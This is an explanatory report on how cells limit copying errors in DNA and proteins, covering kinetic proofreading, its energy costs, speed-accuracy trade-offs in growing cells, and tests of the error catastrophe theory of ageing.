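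A polymerase can select nucleotides by speed as well as by binding strength. Pigolotti and Sartori explain the difference with a gas that spreads from a central chamber into a correct chamber and a wrong one. If the doors are the same width but the correct chamber is larger, as in selection by binding strength, most of the gas ends up there once it has had time to settle. If the chambers are the same size but the correct one has a wider door, as in selection by speed, the sorting is best at the start and fades as gas leaks back. Selection by speed needs energy because the enzyme has to lock each nucleotide in place before the advantage disappears.

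*Significant contribution of the 3′→5′ exonuclease activity to the high fidelity*, from 2014, examined human DNA polymerase epsilon with its proofreading disabled. The enzyme bound correct nucleotides 10 to 100 times as tightly as wrong ones and added them 48 to 30,000 times as fast. Its error rate ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million, depending on which bases were involved.

The second check is the exonuclease, a part of the enzyme that cuts nucleotides off the end of the new strand. A mismatch at the end slows the addition of the next nucleotide, giving the end of the strand time to move to the cutting site. According to the 2018 review, this makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate.

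It could be larger still for the polymerase of T7, a virus that infects bacteria. *Substrate specificity and proposed structure of the proofreading complex*, from 2022, used measured reaction rates to simulate the fate of a single mismatch. The exonuclease removed about 99.5 per cent of mismatches before the polymerase added another nucleotide. When the polymerase did add one, it usually stalled, giving the exonuclease another chance to cut back past the mismatch. Fewer than one mismatch in 20,000 remained after both chances. The simulation excludes DNA damage and other sources of mutation, so it shows what the enzyme can do under good conditions.

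Mismatch repair comes last, after the polymerase has moved on. Separate proteins find places where the two strands don't match, cut out a stretch of the new strand and fill the gap. The repair has to target the new strand, but a mismatch looks the same whichever strand is wrong. Repairing either strand at random would make half the errors permanent. In *E. coli*, the new strand can be identified because, for a short time after copying, it lacks the small chemical groups that the cell adds to its DNA.

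Herr and colleagues measured the effect of this repair by deleting one of its genes from yeast cells whose polymerase could not proofread. The mutation rate rose 157-fold on average, so the repair system had been removing more than 99 per cent of the errors.

The next table follows a human cell, which has about 12.8 billion nucleotides to copy, through all three checks. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*, a 2026 paper, gives the estimates for the last three rows. The first row is this report's calculation from base-pairing energies.

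| Stage | Errors per nucleotide | Errors in the whole cell |
|---|---|---|
| Base-pairing energy alone | 1 in 100 | about 130 million |
| After base selection | 1 in 100,000 | about 130,000 |
| After the exonuclease | 1 in 10 million | about 1,300 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

The last row is the least certain, because it assumes that mismatch repair removes 999 of every 1,000 errors. At the efficiency that Herr and colleagues found in yeast, about eight errors would remain. Repair also works much better at some places in the genome than at others, which an average doesn't show. However, *Thermodynamic cost, speed, fluctuations, and error reduction of biological copy machines* (Song and Hyeon, 2020) also gives a final rate of about one in 10 billion for *E. coli*.

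### Selecting amino acids for a protein

A protein can contain a wrong amino acid because an enzyme loaded the tRNA wrongly or because the ribosome accepted the wrong tRNA. The ribosome checks the tRNA against the messenger RNA but does not check the attached amino acid, so it cannot correct a loading error. Hopfield and colleagues estimated that valine loaded onto the wrong tRNA has a better than even chance of ending up in a protein.

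Song and Hyeon describe the ribosome's selection in four steps. EF-Tu brings in a tRNA carrying an amino acid and a molecule of GTP, a fuel similar to ATP. The tRNA's three-letter anticodon pairs with the next codon, or three letters, of the message. EF-Tu then splits the GTP and changes shape. Finally, either the ribosome joins the amino acid to the chain and moves on, or the tRNA falls off and the ribosome starts again with another.

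A tRNA with two or three mismatched letters leaves the ribosome before EF-Tu splits its GTP. A tRNA with a single mismatch can go through every step, and it binds and falls off at about the same rates as a correct tRNA. The correct tRNA has an advantage because EF-Tu splits GTP much faster when carrying it, and the ribosome then adds its amino acid much faster. The ribosome thus combines Hopfield's second check with selection by speed.

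Most estimates of the final error rate fall between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 amino acids. Song and Hyeon's model, which uses measured reaction rates and 42 kinds of tRNA, gives about one in 1,000 at 16 amino acids per second, in line with experiments on *E. coli*. Hopfield and colleagues cite a rate of three in 10,000 for valine replacing isoleucine. Loading errors at one in 18,000 would account for less than a fifth of those replacements, so most of the replacements probably happen at the ribosome, unless the cell contains much more valine than isoleucine.

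EF-Tu is itself a protein, which ribosomes make from 394 amino acids. If errors are independent, about 67 per cent of its copies would be perfect at an error rate of one in 1,000, about 89 per cent at three in 10,000, and only about one in 600 million at 5 per cent. These figures are calculations for this reference. Many imperfect copies still work, and a faulty protein molecule does not pass its error to later copies as faulty DNA does, which helps to explain why cells tolerate so many more errors in proteins than in DNA.

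### Where the costs fall

The enzyme uses 270 ATP for each wrongly loaded tRNA it makes, but it hardly ever makes one. If valine and isoleucine are equally common, rejecting valine adds only about 0.015 ATP per correct product, while discarding activated isoleucine adds 0.5 ATP. About 97 per cent of the extra ATP is therefore used to discard the right amino acid (this report's calculation from the measurements of Hopfield and colleagues). The cell can reuse the discarded isoleucine, so it loses mainly energy and time.

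The same reasoning applies to DNA. Replacing 130,000 wrong nucleotides out of 12.8 billion adds only 0.001 per cent to the material a human cell needs, so the extra material needed depends mainly on how many correct nucleotides the exonuclease removes. To remove 99.5 per cent of mismatches and only 1 per cent of correct ends, the ratio of the cutting rate to the rate of adding the next nucleotide would have to be about 20,000 times higher at mismatches than at correct ends (calculated for this report). Such a large difference is plausible because a mismatch both slows the next addition and makes cutting more likely.

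Each nucleotide carries a chain of three phosphate groups that supplies the energy for adding it to the strand. The polymerase releases two of the phosphates as it adds the nucleotide, so a nucleotide that the exonuclease cuts off has only one left. The cell must use energy to replace the other two before it can reuse the nucleotide.

A ribosome normally uses two GTP for each amino acid, one when EF-Tu delivers the tRNA and one to move along the mRNA. Proofreading increases the GTP used for delivery. In Song and Hyeon's model of one codon, rejected near-match tRNAs used slightly more GTP than correct tRNAs that fell off, but together these used far less than the successful additions. Each rejection also makes the ribosome wait for another tRNA. Yet when Song and Hyeon reduced proofreading to a hundredth of its normal rate, the time to finish a protein became much more variable. This is probably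 because the ribosome adds amino acids from near-match tRNAs slowly and could no longer reject those tRNAs quickly, so they stayed on it longer.

Several mild checks can be cheaper than a severe one. Ehrenberg and Blomberg analysed schemes with any number of checks after a single fuelled step, and found that the cheapest arrangement divides the work equally between them. In the example with f₀ = 1/100, a single check has to discard 90 per cent of correct units to reach one error in 9,000. Two equal checks can reach the same accuracy by discarding about 16 per cent in total, and fuel use falls from 10 molecules per correct product to 1.2. (The calculation is ours and assumes that molecules cannot move backwards through either check.)

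*Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* describes the exonuclease as much more energy-efficient than mismatch repair, and says that correcting each error takes more energy as fidelity rises. The exonuclease is usually part of the polymerase and cuts back a short distance, while mismatch repair needs several separate proteins and replaces a longer stretch of DNA. The cell also has to make those proteins and copy their genes whether or not there is an error to correct.

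The extra genes are a small burden, however. In *E. coli*, the exonuclease is a separate protein whose gene takes up less than a thousandth of the genome. The exonuclease removes at least 99 per cent of the polymerase's errors, which greatly increases the length of genome that selection can maintain.

### Physical limits on energy and accuracy

Fuel sets a final limit on accuracy. ATP and GTP can drive reactions in one direction because cells keep them far more concentrated, relative to their breakdown products, than they would be at equilibrium. Ehrenberg and Blomberg estimated this excess at about 10 billion-fold for the ATP used to load tRNAs and about 10 million-fold for the GTP used on the ribosome. Even with this excess, molecules eventually begin to enter through the discard route, and additional checks then cannot improve accuracy. The 180-fold improvement in loading isoleucine is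 far smaller than the 10 billion-fold excess of ATP, which suggests that something other than the size of that excess limits the enzyme's accuracy.

Wong and colleagues looked for a minimum energy cost. In their numerical calculations, whenever right and wrong molecules differed only in how quickly they fell off, the energy dissipated per correct product was greater than

kT × ln(f₀/f)

A hundredfold improvement would therefore require at least 4.6 kT of energy. Based on Ehrenberg and Blomberg's estimate of the excess, splitting one GTP molecule releases about 16 kT, which would be more than enough.

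The formula is not a general law, because real enzymes can also process correct molecules faster than wrong ones. Wong and colleagues compared it with measurements on normal *E. coli* ribosomes, an error-prone mutant and a hyperaccurate one. All three used much more energy than the formula requires. The T7 polymerase used much less, even though it was about 1,000 times as accurate as the best of the ribosomes.

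Another bound, the thermodynamic uncertainty relation, applies to almost any steadily running molecular process, but it concerns regularity and not copying errors. The energy the process uses, multiplied by the square of the relative variation in its output, must be at least 2 kT. If the number of nucleotides an enzyme adds in a fixed time is to vary by only 10 per cent, the enzyme must use at least 200 kT in that time. For 1 per cent, it must use at least 20,000 kT. The number includes every nucleotide added, whether right or wrong.

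Song and Hyeon calculated that the product is about 10 kT for the T7 polymerase without its exonuclease and about 45 kT for the *E. coli* ribosome, or 5 and 22 times the minimum. It is between 7 and 15 kT for biological motors that haul cargo around the cell, and 100 kT or more for a molecular clock that keeps daily time in some bacteria. So both enzymes are fairly efficient by this measure, though the figure for the polymerase leaves out the energy used in proofreading.

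A cell may not always have to give up speed or energy to gain accuracy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that the trade-off is strict only when an enzyme already performs as well as its reaction rates allow. Below that limit, an enzyme can improve in one of these respects without getting worse in the others. The paper also argues that real proofreading enzymes have evolved close to the limit, so they have little room left for such improvement.

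The ribosome seems to fit this description. In Song and Hyeon's model, proofreading five times as fast would lower its error rate and reduce the uncertainty product from 45 to about 30 kT. But the natural ribosome already works near its maximum speed, and the extra proofreading would slow it down.

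## Speed against accuracy in growing cells

More checking reduces the material a cell wastes on faulty products, but it also slows the production of good ones. A cell should therefore multiply fastest at an intermediate error rate, and natural selection should push error rates towards it.

### The optimum for making proteins

Kurland and Ehrenberg (1987), in *Growth-Optimizing Accuracy of Gene Expression*, applied this idea to the way cells make proteins. A bacterium has to double its protein before it can divide, so its growth depends on how fast its ribosomes work and how good their products are. In a later account of the theory, Johansson, Lovmar and Ehrenberg (2008), in *Rate and accuracy of bacterial protein synthesis revisited*, give the formula

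growth rate = R × v × q / P

Here R is the concentration of working ribosomes, v is the number of amino acids each one adds per second, q is the quality of the finished proteins, and P is the concentration of amino acids in all the cell's protein. Greater accuracy raises q but lowers v, because a stricter ribosome also rejects more of the correct tRNAs.

The loss of speed is small at first and then steep. Suppose the ribosome selects each tRNA in two equal steps, each of which can favour a right tRNA over a wrong one by a factor of at most d. If the two steps together favour the right one by a factor of A, the ribosome accepts right tRNAs at a fraction

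((d − √A) / (d − 1))²

of the greatest possible rate. At one per cent of the maximum accuracy, this fraction is still about 81 per cent. At the maximum it is zero, so a ribosome that used all its selectivity would never make anything.

Johansson and colleagues set d at 30,000, made a rough estimate of how errors affect protein quality, and put the optimal error rate at about one in 100,000 amino acids. The next table, calculated for this report, uses the same formula but makes the simpler assumption that a single error makes a protein useless. Each protein has 300 amino acids, and growth is proportional to the number of working proteins made per second.

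| Errors per amino acid | Speed, as a share of the maximum | Proteins without errors | Growth, as a share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| 1 in 43,000 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97.9% | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 93.5% | nearly 100% | 93.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 80.0% | nearly 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 in 100 million | 44.4% | nearly 100% | 44.4% |

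On these assumptions, the best error rate is about one in 43,000. For the optimum to be one in 100,000, each error would have to reduce growth about three and a half times as much, perhaps because faulty proteins can do harm as well as fail to work. But the exact rate makes little difference, since any rate between one in 10,000 and one in 300,000 gives growth within 2 per cent of the best.

Biologists have known of bacteria with unusually accurate ribosomes since the 1960s. According to *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed*, these hyperaccurate mutants grow slowly because they make protein slowly. Johansson and colleagues report that mutants with error-prone ribosomes also grow more slowly than normal bacteria. The hyperaccurate mutants are the better evidence for an optimal level of accuracy, because they grow more slowly even though their ribosomes make fewer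 errors. The error-prone mutants alone would be weak evidence, since most damage to a ribosome probably slows growth.

Normal bacteria do not translate as fast as they could. The D-stem study selected bacteria with a mutant tRNA that speeds up translation but causes more errors. If a single change in a tRNA can add speed and normal bacteria lack that change, the extra speed is probably not worth the errors.

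### Measuring the trade-off

Slowing a ribosome can make it more accurate. Thompson and Karim (1982), in *The accuracy of protein biosynthesis is limited by its speed*, swapped the GTP that arrives with each tRNA for a similar molecule that reacts more slowly. Wrong tRNAs then had more time to fall off, and the ribosomes selected the right ones with high fidelity.

Johansson, Zhang and Ehrenberg (2012), in *Genetic code translation displays a linear trade-off between efficiency and accuracy*, measured how much speed ribosomes lose for each gain in accuracy. Using purified parts from *E. coli*, they mixed the tRNA for lysine, which should read the codon AAA, with ribosomes displaying either AAA or a codon with one wrong letter. They timed how quickly EF-Tu, the protein that delivers the tRNA, split its GTP, which marks the end of the first selection. They varied the accuracy by adding magnesium.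 The largest dose made the ribosomes accept the tRNA three times as readily at AAA, but almost 100 times as readily at the wrong codon GAA.

For every wrong codon, the ribosome's efficiency at AAA fell in a straight line as accuracy rose. The lines reached zero at accuracies between about 1,500 and 25,000, depending on which letter was wrong. If a cell gave up 10 per cent of its efficiency, the first selection would favour the right codon by a factor of only 150 to 2,500. Johansson, Zhang and Ehrenberg suggest that proofreading evolved to provide more accuracy than this without a severe loss of speed. With GAA as the wrong codon and a 10 per cent loss of efficiency, they measured a factor of 500 from the first selection, and proofreading multiplied this by 10 to give 5,000. Without added magnesium, the total rose to 150,000, but efficiency fell to a third of its maximum.

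It is less clear how much efficiency living cells give up. Errors counted in living bacteria imply a loss of more than 2 per cent, though the counting method probably overstates the errors. The concentration of free magnesium inside *E. coli* implies a loss of more than 40 per cent. Such a large loss is plausible if the hardest mistakes to avoid determine how strict the ribosome has to be. We calculate that a ribosome would have to give up about 37 per cent of its efficiency to hold errors at AAU, the worst of the wrong codons, to one in 100,000, assuming that proofreading is as selective as the first step. Growth would fall by less, because accepting a tRNA is only one step in adding an amino acid.

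Zhang, Ieong and colleagues (2016), in *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs*, found that total accuracy varied by five orders of magnitude, depending on the tRNA and on the type and position of the mismatch. The ribosome's average error rate therefore depends heavily on a few error-prone combinations.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2018), in *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence of an RNA virus*, found evidence that the high mutation rate of RNA viruses is a by-product of fast copying. Many virologists have argued that this high rate helps the viruses adapt, but a poliovirus with an unusually accurate polymerase adapted about as well as the normal virus, though it multiplied more slowly. When the researchers selected for fast replication, the accurate virus lost its extra accuracy or made up for the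 lost speed through other changes. In mice, it caused illness later than the normal virus. Restoring its speed also restored its virulence, but restoring only its error rate did not.

### Speed first, within tolerable errors

Banerjee, Kolomeisky and Igoshin (2017), in *Elucidating interplay of speed and accuracy in biological error correction*, calculated speed and accuracy together for two enzymes, the DNA polymerase of the virus T7 and the *E. coli* ribosome. They modeled each enzyme as a set of states, such as empty, holding a correct unit, holding a wrong unit, or checking the unit it holds. The enzyme moves randomly between these states, at rates taken from earlier experiments, until it completes either a correct product or a wrong one.

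Mathematicians call this a first-passage problem, because it concerns when a random process first reaches an end point. The odds of reaching the wrong product before the right one give the error rate. The average time to reach the right product gives the speed, and the number of fuelled steps along the way gives the energy used. Banerjee and colleagues could then vary a reaction rate in the model and calculate the effect on all three, without finding a mutant with that rate.

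Some changes improved both speed and accuracy. Where the two conflicted, the natural rates were close to those that gave the greatest speed, even though slower settings would have produced fewer errors. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that speed matters more than accuracy for both enzymes, as long as the error rate is tolerable. However, going as fast as possible can use too much energy. For protein synthesis, running one or two per cent below the maximum speed kept accuracy high and saved a significant amount of energy.

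Mallory, Kolomeisky and Igoshin, in *Trade-Offs between Error, Speed, Noise and Energy Dissipation in Biological Processes*, extended the comparison to include noise, the random variation in how long each product takes. In both enzymes, they ranked speed first in importance and energy use second. *Speed, dissipation, and error in kinetic proofreading* (2012) suggests why this ranking might be common. In large proofreading networks, allowing a somewhat higher error rate can make the process exponentially faster.

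The conclusion depends on what counts as tolerable. The polymerase is about 1,000 times as accurate as the ribosome, so its limit must be stricter, as expected when descendants inherit the errors. Kurland and Ehrenberg's theory suggests defining a ribosome's error rate as tolerable if reducing it would slow growth more than the better proteins would speed it up.

### When errors cause delays

Errors can slow a ribosome down, just as greater accuracy can. Johansson, Lovmar and Ehrenberg calculated how fast a ribosome would work among tRNAs in realistic proportions, where only 2 per cent match the next codon. In their calculation, a more selective ribosome at first added amino acids faster, because wrong tRNAs occupied it for less time. It slowed down only when its accuracy came close to the limit.

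The delay can be much longer when a wrong unit has already joined the chain. A mismatched nucleotide leaves the end of a new DNA strand out of line, and the next nucleotide may then take up to 1,000 times as long to attach. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, include these stalls in the time needed to copy a strand of L nucleotides:

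T ≈ L × t + L × u × τ

Here t is the time per nucleotide without stalls, u is the error rate and τ is the length of a stall. Proofreading increases t but reduces u, so it shortens the total time to copy the strand if stalls are long enough.

*When proofreading improves both speed and accuracy* (Biswas and Mahadevan, 2026) derives exact formulas for a process of this kind. The table applies them to an imaginary copier that initially gets one unit in 100 wrong. The copier takes 1 millisecond to find each unit, then waits another millisecond after a right unit or one second after a wrong one before continuing. While it waits, it may cut off the last unit and try again, and it cuts right and wrong units at the same rate. The numbers were calculated for this report, assuming random waiting times with these averages.

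| Correct units cut off | Final error rate | Average time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 | 12.0 ms |
| 1% | 1 in 1,100 | 2.9 ms |
| 9% | 1 in 9,100 | 2.2 ms |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 3.0 ms |
| 91% | 1 in 90,000 | 12.1 ms |

At its fastest setting, the copier is more than five times as fast as it is with no checking, and about 90 times as accurate. Checking beyond that point still improves accuracy but slows the copier.

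Biswas and Mahadevan also show that both the average length of stalls and the variation in their length matter. If a few stalls are extremely long, they account for much of the lost time, and removing the wrong unit cuts them short. When stalls are much longer than every other step and fewer than half the units are wrong, a little proofreading always improves both speed and accuracy. When more than half are wrong, it improves both only if the stalls also vary enough in length.

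Proofreading could evolve even if accuracy brought no benefit of its own. Ravasio and colleagues simulated the evolution of a polymerase with seven states and random reaction rates, which at first used no energy source. They selected variants only for speed in copying a long strand. The error rate still fell, and energy use rose. The enzyme took longer over each nucleotide when it was not stalled, but it stalled so much less often that it finished sooner.

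They found a similar effect in simulated cells that could divide after assembling any structure of a certain size, even if its parts were out of order. Misplaced parts slowed further growth. When selected only for speed, the cells evolved to take apart partly built structures more often, and the finished structures became more orderly.

Experiments provide some support. In the 2022 abstract *Higher accuracy due to higher speeds in copying information*, Ravasio, Husain and colleagues note that mutations that make proofreading polymerases less accurate generally also make them slower or cause them to copy shorter stretches. The group published its full study in *Science* in February 2026. According to the University of Chicago's *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*, the idea came from laboratory experiments in which error-prone polymerases were unexpectedly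 slow.

In the 2024 paper, Ravasio and colleagues plotted existing data on 213 variants of a DNA polymerase that copies a plasmid, a small loose piece of DNA. Error rates varied by four orders of magnitude, and the more accurate variants generally did more copying. The data do not show that stalling was the cause, because a mutation that damages an enzyme could easily make it both slower and less accurate for separate reasons. The measure of speed, the number of plasmid copies in each cell, was also indirect because it depends on how far the polymerase travels before falling off as well as on how fast it moves.

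Selection for speed probably explains the origin of proofreading better than it explains the accuracy of modern polymerases. Suppose the imaginary copier started with one error in 10,000 to 100,000, as real DNA polymerases do. By calculations made for this report, with the same waiting times, the amount of cutting that minimises copying time would make the copier only three to ten times as accurate and save at most 4 per cent of that time. If it cut wrong units 20 times as fast as right ones, the same calculations give a 14- to 45-fold improvement in accuracy. Real exonucleases improve accuracy 100 to 1,000 times, so most of them must have evolved under some pressure besides speed, unless stalls in cells last much longer than in the example.

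Ravasio has also asked whether stalling can evolve. If a polymerase could easily lose the tendency to stall, selection for speed might remove the stalls and leave the errors. However, the misalignment that causes stalling seems hard to avoid, since it occurs even when RNA copies without an enzyme.

### Why error rates stop falling

Selection against harmful mutations would explain why polymerases became more accurate than speed requires, but not why they stopped improving. One possibility, as in Kurland and Ehrenberg's theory, is that past some point greater accuracy slows growth enough to outweigh its benefit. Another is the drift barrier, proposed by the geneticist Michael Lynch. As the error rate falls, each further improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations and so brings a smaller advantage. Eventually the advantage is so small that whether the improvement spreads depends on chance,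 or genetic drift. The error rate then stops falling even if greater accuracy has no drawbacks.

As with Muller's ratchet, chance matters more in small populations. An advantage has to be larger than roughly 1/N to spread reliably, where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would be equally influential. In a population that reproduces without sex, the growth lost to harmful mutations eventually equals the rate at which they arise. If one division in 2,000 produces a harmful mutation, a polymerase that makes 10 per cent fewer errors therefore brings an advantage of about one in 20,000. In an effective population of 10,000, that is too small to spread reliably. In one of 100 million, it is 5,000 times as large as it needs to be. (This example is a calculation for this report.)

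Sung, Lynch and colleagues compared species in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) and found the pattern the hypothesis predicts. Mutation rates per generation were lower in species with larger effective populations and in those with more coding DNA for mutations to damage. The comparison supports the hypothesis but is not conclusive, partly because a generation of a large animal includes many cell divisions, each with its own errors.

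Bacterial error rates are harder to explain this way. In the example with 100 million individuals, even an improvement of 0.01 per cent would give an advantage above the barrier, so error rates should fall much further before drift stops the decline. Greater accuracy may have a drawback that stops it sooner. Alternatively, mutations that impair a polymerase may so outnumber those that improve it that they cancel the gains.

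If a trade-off with growth limits accuracy, a more accurate mutant should grow more slowly than its rivals, at least until they have accumulated harmful mutations. If drift is the only obstacle, the mutant should grow at least as fast. Hyperaccurate ribosomes and the accurate poliovirus both slow growth, so a trade-off explains them better. DNA polymerases may be different, since the more accurate of the 213 variants generally did more copying. But all of those variants came from one enzyme, and most were probably damaged versions of it, so they provide little evidence about whether an enzyme more accurate than the natural one would be slower.

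The strength of selection may matter as well. Wong and colleagues used Banerjee and colleagues' reaction rates and found that the T7 polymerase works about 100 times as fast as the ribosome while dissipating energy at about a hundredth of the ribosome's rate. They infer that evolution has tuned the machinery for copying DNA much more finely than that for making proteins. The ribosome might never match the polymerase because the two enzymes do different chemistry, but stronger selection against errors in DNA could also explain the difference.

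Genetic drift and the effect of accuracy on growth can also jointly determine the error rate. In the table of ribosome error rates, one error in 40,000 and one in 50,000 are both near the optimum, and their growth rates differ by less than one part in 10,000. The optimum depends on how much accuracy slows growth, but in an effective population of a few thousand, drift could easily move the error rate from one of these values to the other.

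## Errors in the machinery that builds the machinery

A cell with a perfect genome can still make faulty proteins, and some of those proteins become parts of the machinery that makes the next ones. Existing ribosomes make all the proteins in new ribosomes, as well as the enzymes that load tRNAs with amino acids and EF-Tu, which delivers the loaded tRNAs. If errors in these proteins make protein synthesis less accurate, the next set will contain more errors, and accuracy may fall again. Proofreading does not rule this out, because it depends on proteins too.

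### Orgel's argument and his correction

In *The Maintenance of the Accuracy of Protein Synthesis* (1963), the chemist Leslie Orgel argued that because no real system works perfectly, errors in the machinery of protein synthesis could multiply until the cell stopped functioning. Biologists took this up as the error catastrophe theory of ageing, but Harley (1979), in *Aging, Protein Synthesis, and Mistranslation in Cultured Human Cells*, points out that Orgel made clear he was not proposing a mechanism of ageing as such.

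In Orgel's first equation, errors grew in proportion to the errors already present, so even the weakest feedback led to exponential growth. Orgel (1970) published a correction under the same title. A ribosome's errors disappear when the cell breaks it down, and they affect the next generation of ribosomes only by causing new errors.

The simplest form of the corrected argument is

e(n+1) = r + a × e(n)

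Here e(n) is the error rate in generation n, r is the error rate of machinery built without faults, and a measures how strongly errors in one generation raise the error rate of the next. A generation is one complete replacement of the machinery.

When a is below 1, the error rate e settles at r/(1 − a), the solution of e = r + a × e. If r is 0.0001 and a is 0.5, the error rate settles at 0.0002, only twice that of a faultless builder. When a is 1 or more, the error rate grows without limit. The table, calculated for this report, shows errors per 10,000 amino acids, starting with proteins made by faultless builders.

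| Generation | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 20 | 57 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | no limit | no limit |

When a is 1.1, about 12 per cent of amino acids are wrong by the fiftieth generation, and a real cell would have died well before then. But after five generations, the values for 0.9 and 1.1 are still fairly close. An experiment therefore has to follow the errors long enough to distinguish a slow approach to a limit from the start of a runaway increase.

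### Builders too faulty to work

In the equation, a is a fixed number, with no account of what determines it. Hoffmann (1974) and Kirkwood and Holliday (1975) addressed this gap with more detailed models of how cells make proteins. Kowald (2016) summarises their main result in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, a paper on self-copying space probes that begins with the example of the cell. Ribosomes that begin below a critical accuracy get worse in each generation until protein synthesis collapses, while those that begin above it converge on a stable error rate. Living cells normally operate above this critical accuracy.

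An important reason for the stability is that a builder too faulty to work makes no further errors. A ribosome with a ruined part may produce nothing, which reduces the cell's output but does not affect the accuracy of the next ribosomes. A ribosome that works at full speed but often adds the wrong amino acid does far more harm.

A simple model made for this report shows how much this matters. Suppose a builder has 1,000 amino acids that must be right. It makes one error in 10,000 if all of them are right, and one in 100 if any is wrong. Suppose also that errors are independent and that the cell replaces all its builders in each generation.

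If faulty builders work as fast as sound ones, the error rate rises from one in 10,000 to almost one in 100 by the fourth generation. If they work at a twentieth of that speed, the error rate settles at about 2.2 in 10,000. About a fifth of the builders are then faulty, but they make only about 1 per cent of the new protein.

In the slow-builder version, however, the cell is stable only against small disturbances. A disturbance that pushes the error rate above about 14 in 10,000 starts a runaway increase, because so few sound builders remain that the faulty ones make a large share of the protein. The error rate climbs to about one in 100, and total output falls to a twentieth of normal. A fixed value of *a* cannot represent this dependence on the size of the disturbance.

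### Streptomycin and bacteria

Edelmann and Gallant (1977), in *On the translational error theory of aging*, tested which of the two outcomes occurs in *E. coli*. Their mode I was a steady rise in errors towards randomness, and their mode II was convergence on a stable error rate, which might or might not be toxic. They raised the error rate with streptomycin, an antibiotic that makes ribosomes misread the genetic code.

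Counting errors in living bacteria requires a protein in which a wrong amino acid stands out. *Mistranslation in E. coli* (1977) describes a method that uses flagellin, the protein that makes up the filaments bacteria use to swim. Flagellin contains no cysteine, so any radioactive cysteine in purified flagellin marks a mistake. Normal bacteria had about six cysteines per 10,000 flagellin molecules, and low doses of the related antibiotics streptomycin or neomycin greatly increased the number.

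Streptomycin causes misreading directly, so an increase in errors is not by itself evidence of feedback. The drug raises r, and the error rate should then climb to a higher level and stop if a stays below 1, or keep climbing if a is 1 or more. The error rate in the bacteria did not keep climbing. Harley cites related work in which a high level of induced errors in *E. coli* did not lead to a catastrophe, and *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of early streptomycin experiments as largely negative.

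Drugs of this type kill bacteria at higher doses, as *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover* notes. That would fit a threshold like the one in the model, but it is weak evidence for one, because a cell full of faulty proteins can die from the damage they cause directly, even if its ribosomes are not getting worse.

### Searches in ageing cells

If runaway errors cause ageing, old cells should make more mistakes than young ones. Harley tested this in human fibroblasts, connective-tissue cells that divide a limited number of times in culture. He starved the cells of histidine, so that ribosomes reaching a histidine codon sometimes added glutamine instead. The substitution changes a protein's electric charge, so he could separate faulty actin, a common protein, from normal actin on a gel. He then used a computer model of protein synthesis to estimate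 how often the same mistake happens in cells with enough histidine.

The error rate was about 1.1 per 10,000 histidine codons in both young and old cultures. It was no higher in cells from old donors or from people with two diseases that resemble early ageing. If a had been 1.1, the error rate would have risen almost sevenfold in 20 generations even without any new errors (this report's calculation, assuming one replacement of the machinery per generation). The estimate is indirect, because Harley had to work back from starved cells to normal ones, but it would probably have revealed a change of that size.

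Three lines of fibroblasts transformed by a tumour virus made two to five times as many errors as the cells they came from, yet they kept growing in culture, so a cell can evidently survive with a raised error rate. The other human and animal cells Harley studied did not suggest that transformation raises errors in general.

Viruses offered another test because they use the host cell's ribosomes to make their proteins. If an old cell's ribosomes were unreliable, viruses grown in it should be defective. Harley reports earlier findings that old fibroblasts fully supported viral growth and that the resulting viruses were no more sensitive to heat than usual. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity*, from 2017, describes similar negative results in animals. Ribosomes from the livers of old mice misread the first two letters of codons no more often than those from young mice, and an enzyme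 purified from the livers of old rats had normal physical and chemical properties.

Other evidence supported the hypothesis. Old cells accumulate enzymes that are easily inactivated by heat, and some insects and mammals fed imitation amino acids made defective proteins and died early. But Harley found at least one contrary example for each piece of supporting evidence. Defective enzymes also don't have to come from mistakes in synthesis, because proteins can be damaged after the ribosome has finished them.

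Biologists still disagree about how conclusive the negative results are. Huber Warner, in *Theories of Biological Aging*, writes that altered proteins build up with age in mammals, but that the error catastrophe theory is no longer viable. *Nucleolar and Ribosomal Dysfunction*, a 2019 review, maintains that no experiment clearly refuted the theory. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, from 2022, mentions some evidence that errors increase as mammalian cells age in culture.

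Zheng and colleagues point out that the older methods could easily miss errors in scarce proteins, and that ribosomes may behave differently in a test tube than in a living cell. A runaway rise in errors that began shortly before death would also be hard to detect, because the affected cells would soon stop making protein. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against a large, steady rise in errors over a cell's life, but weaker evidence against a small or late one.

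### Accuracy and lifespan

More recent research has found that accuracy does affect how long organisms live. *Accurate translation is important for longevity* (Ke, Seluanov and Gorbunova, 2018) recounts that biologists largely discounted translation errors as a cause of ageing after the negative results of the 1980s, until a comparison of rodents revived interest. *Error-prone translation as a driver of proteostasis collapse and neurodegeneration* (2025) reports that rodent species that make proteins more accurately tend to have longer maximum lifespans. Such comparisons are open to doubt because species differ in many other ways.

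Changing accuracy within a species is a better test. *Increased fidelity of protein synthesis extends lifespan*, from 2021, reports that yeast with error-prone ribosomes die sooner than normal yeast, and that greater accuracy can lengthen life. The 2022 mouse study found premature ageing in animals with error-prone protein synthesis.

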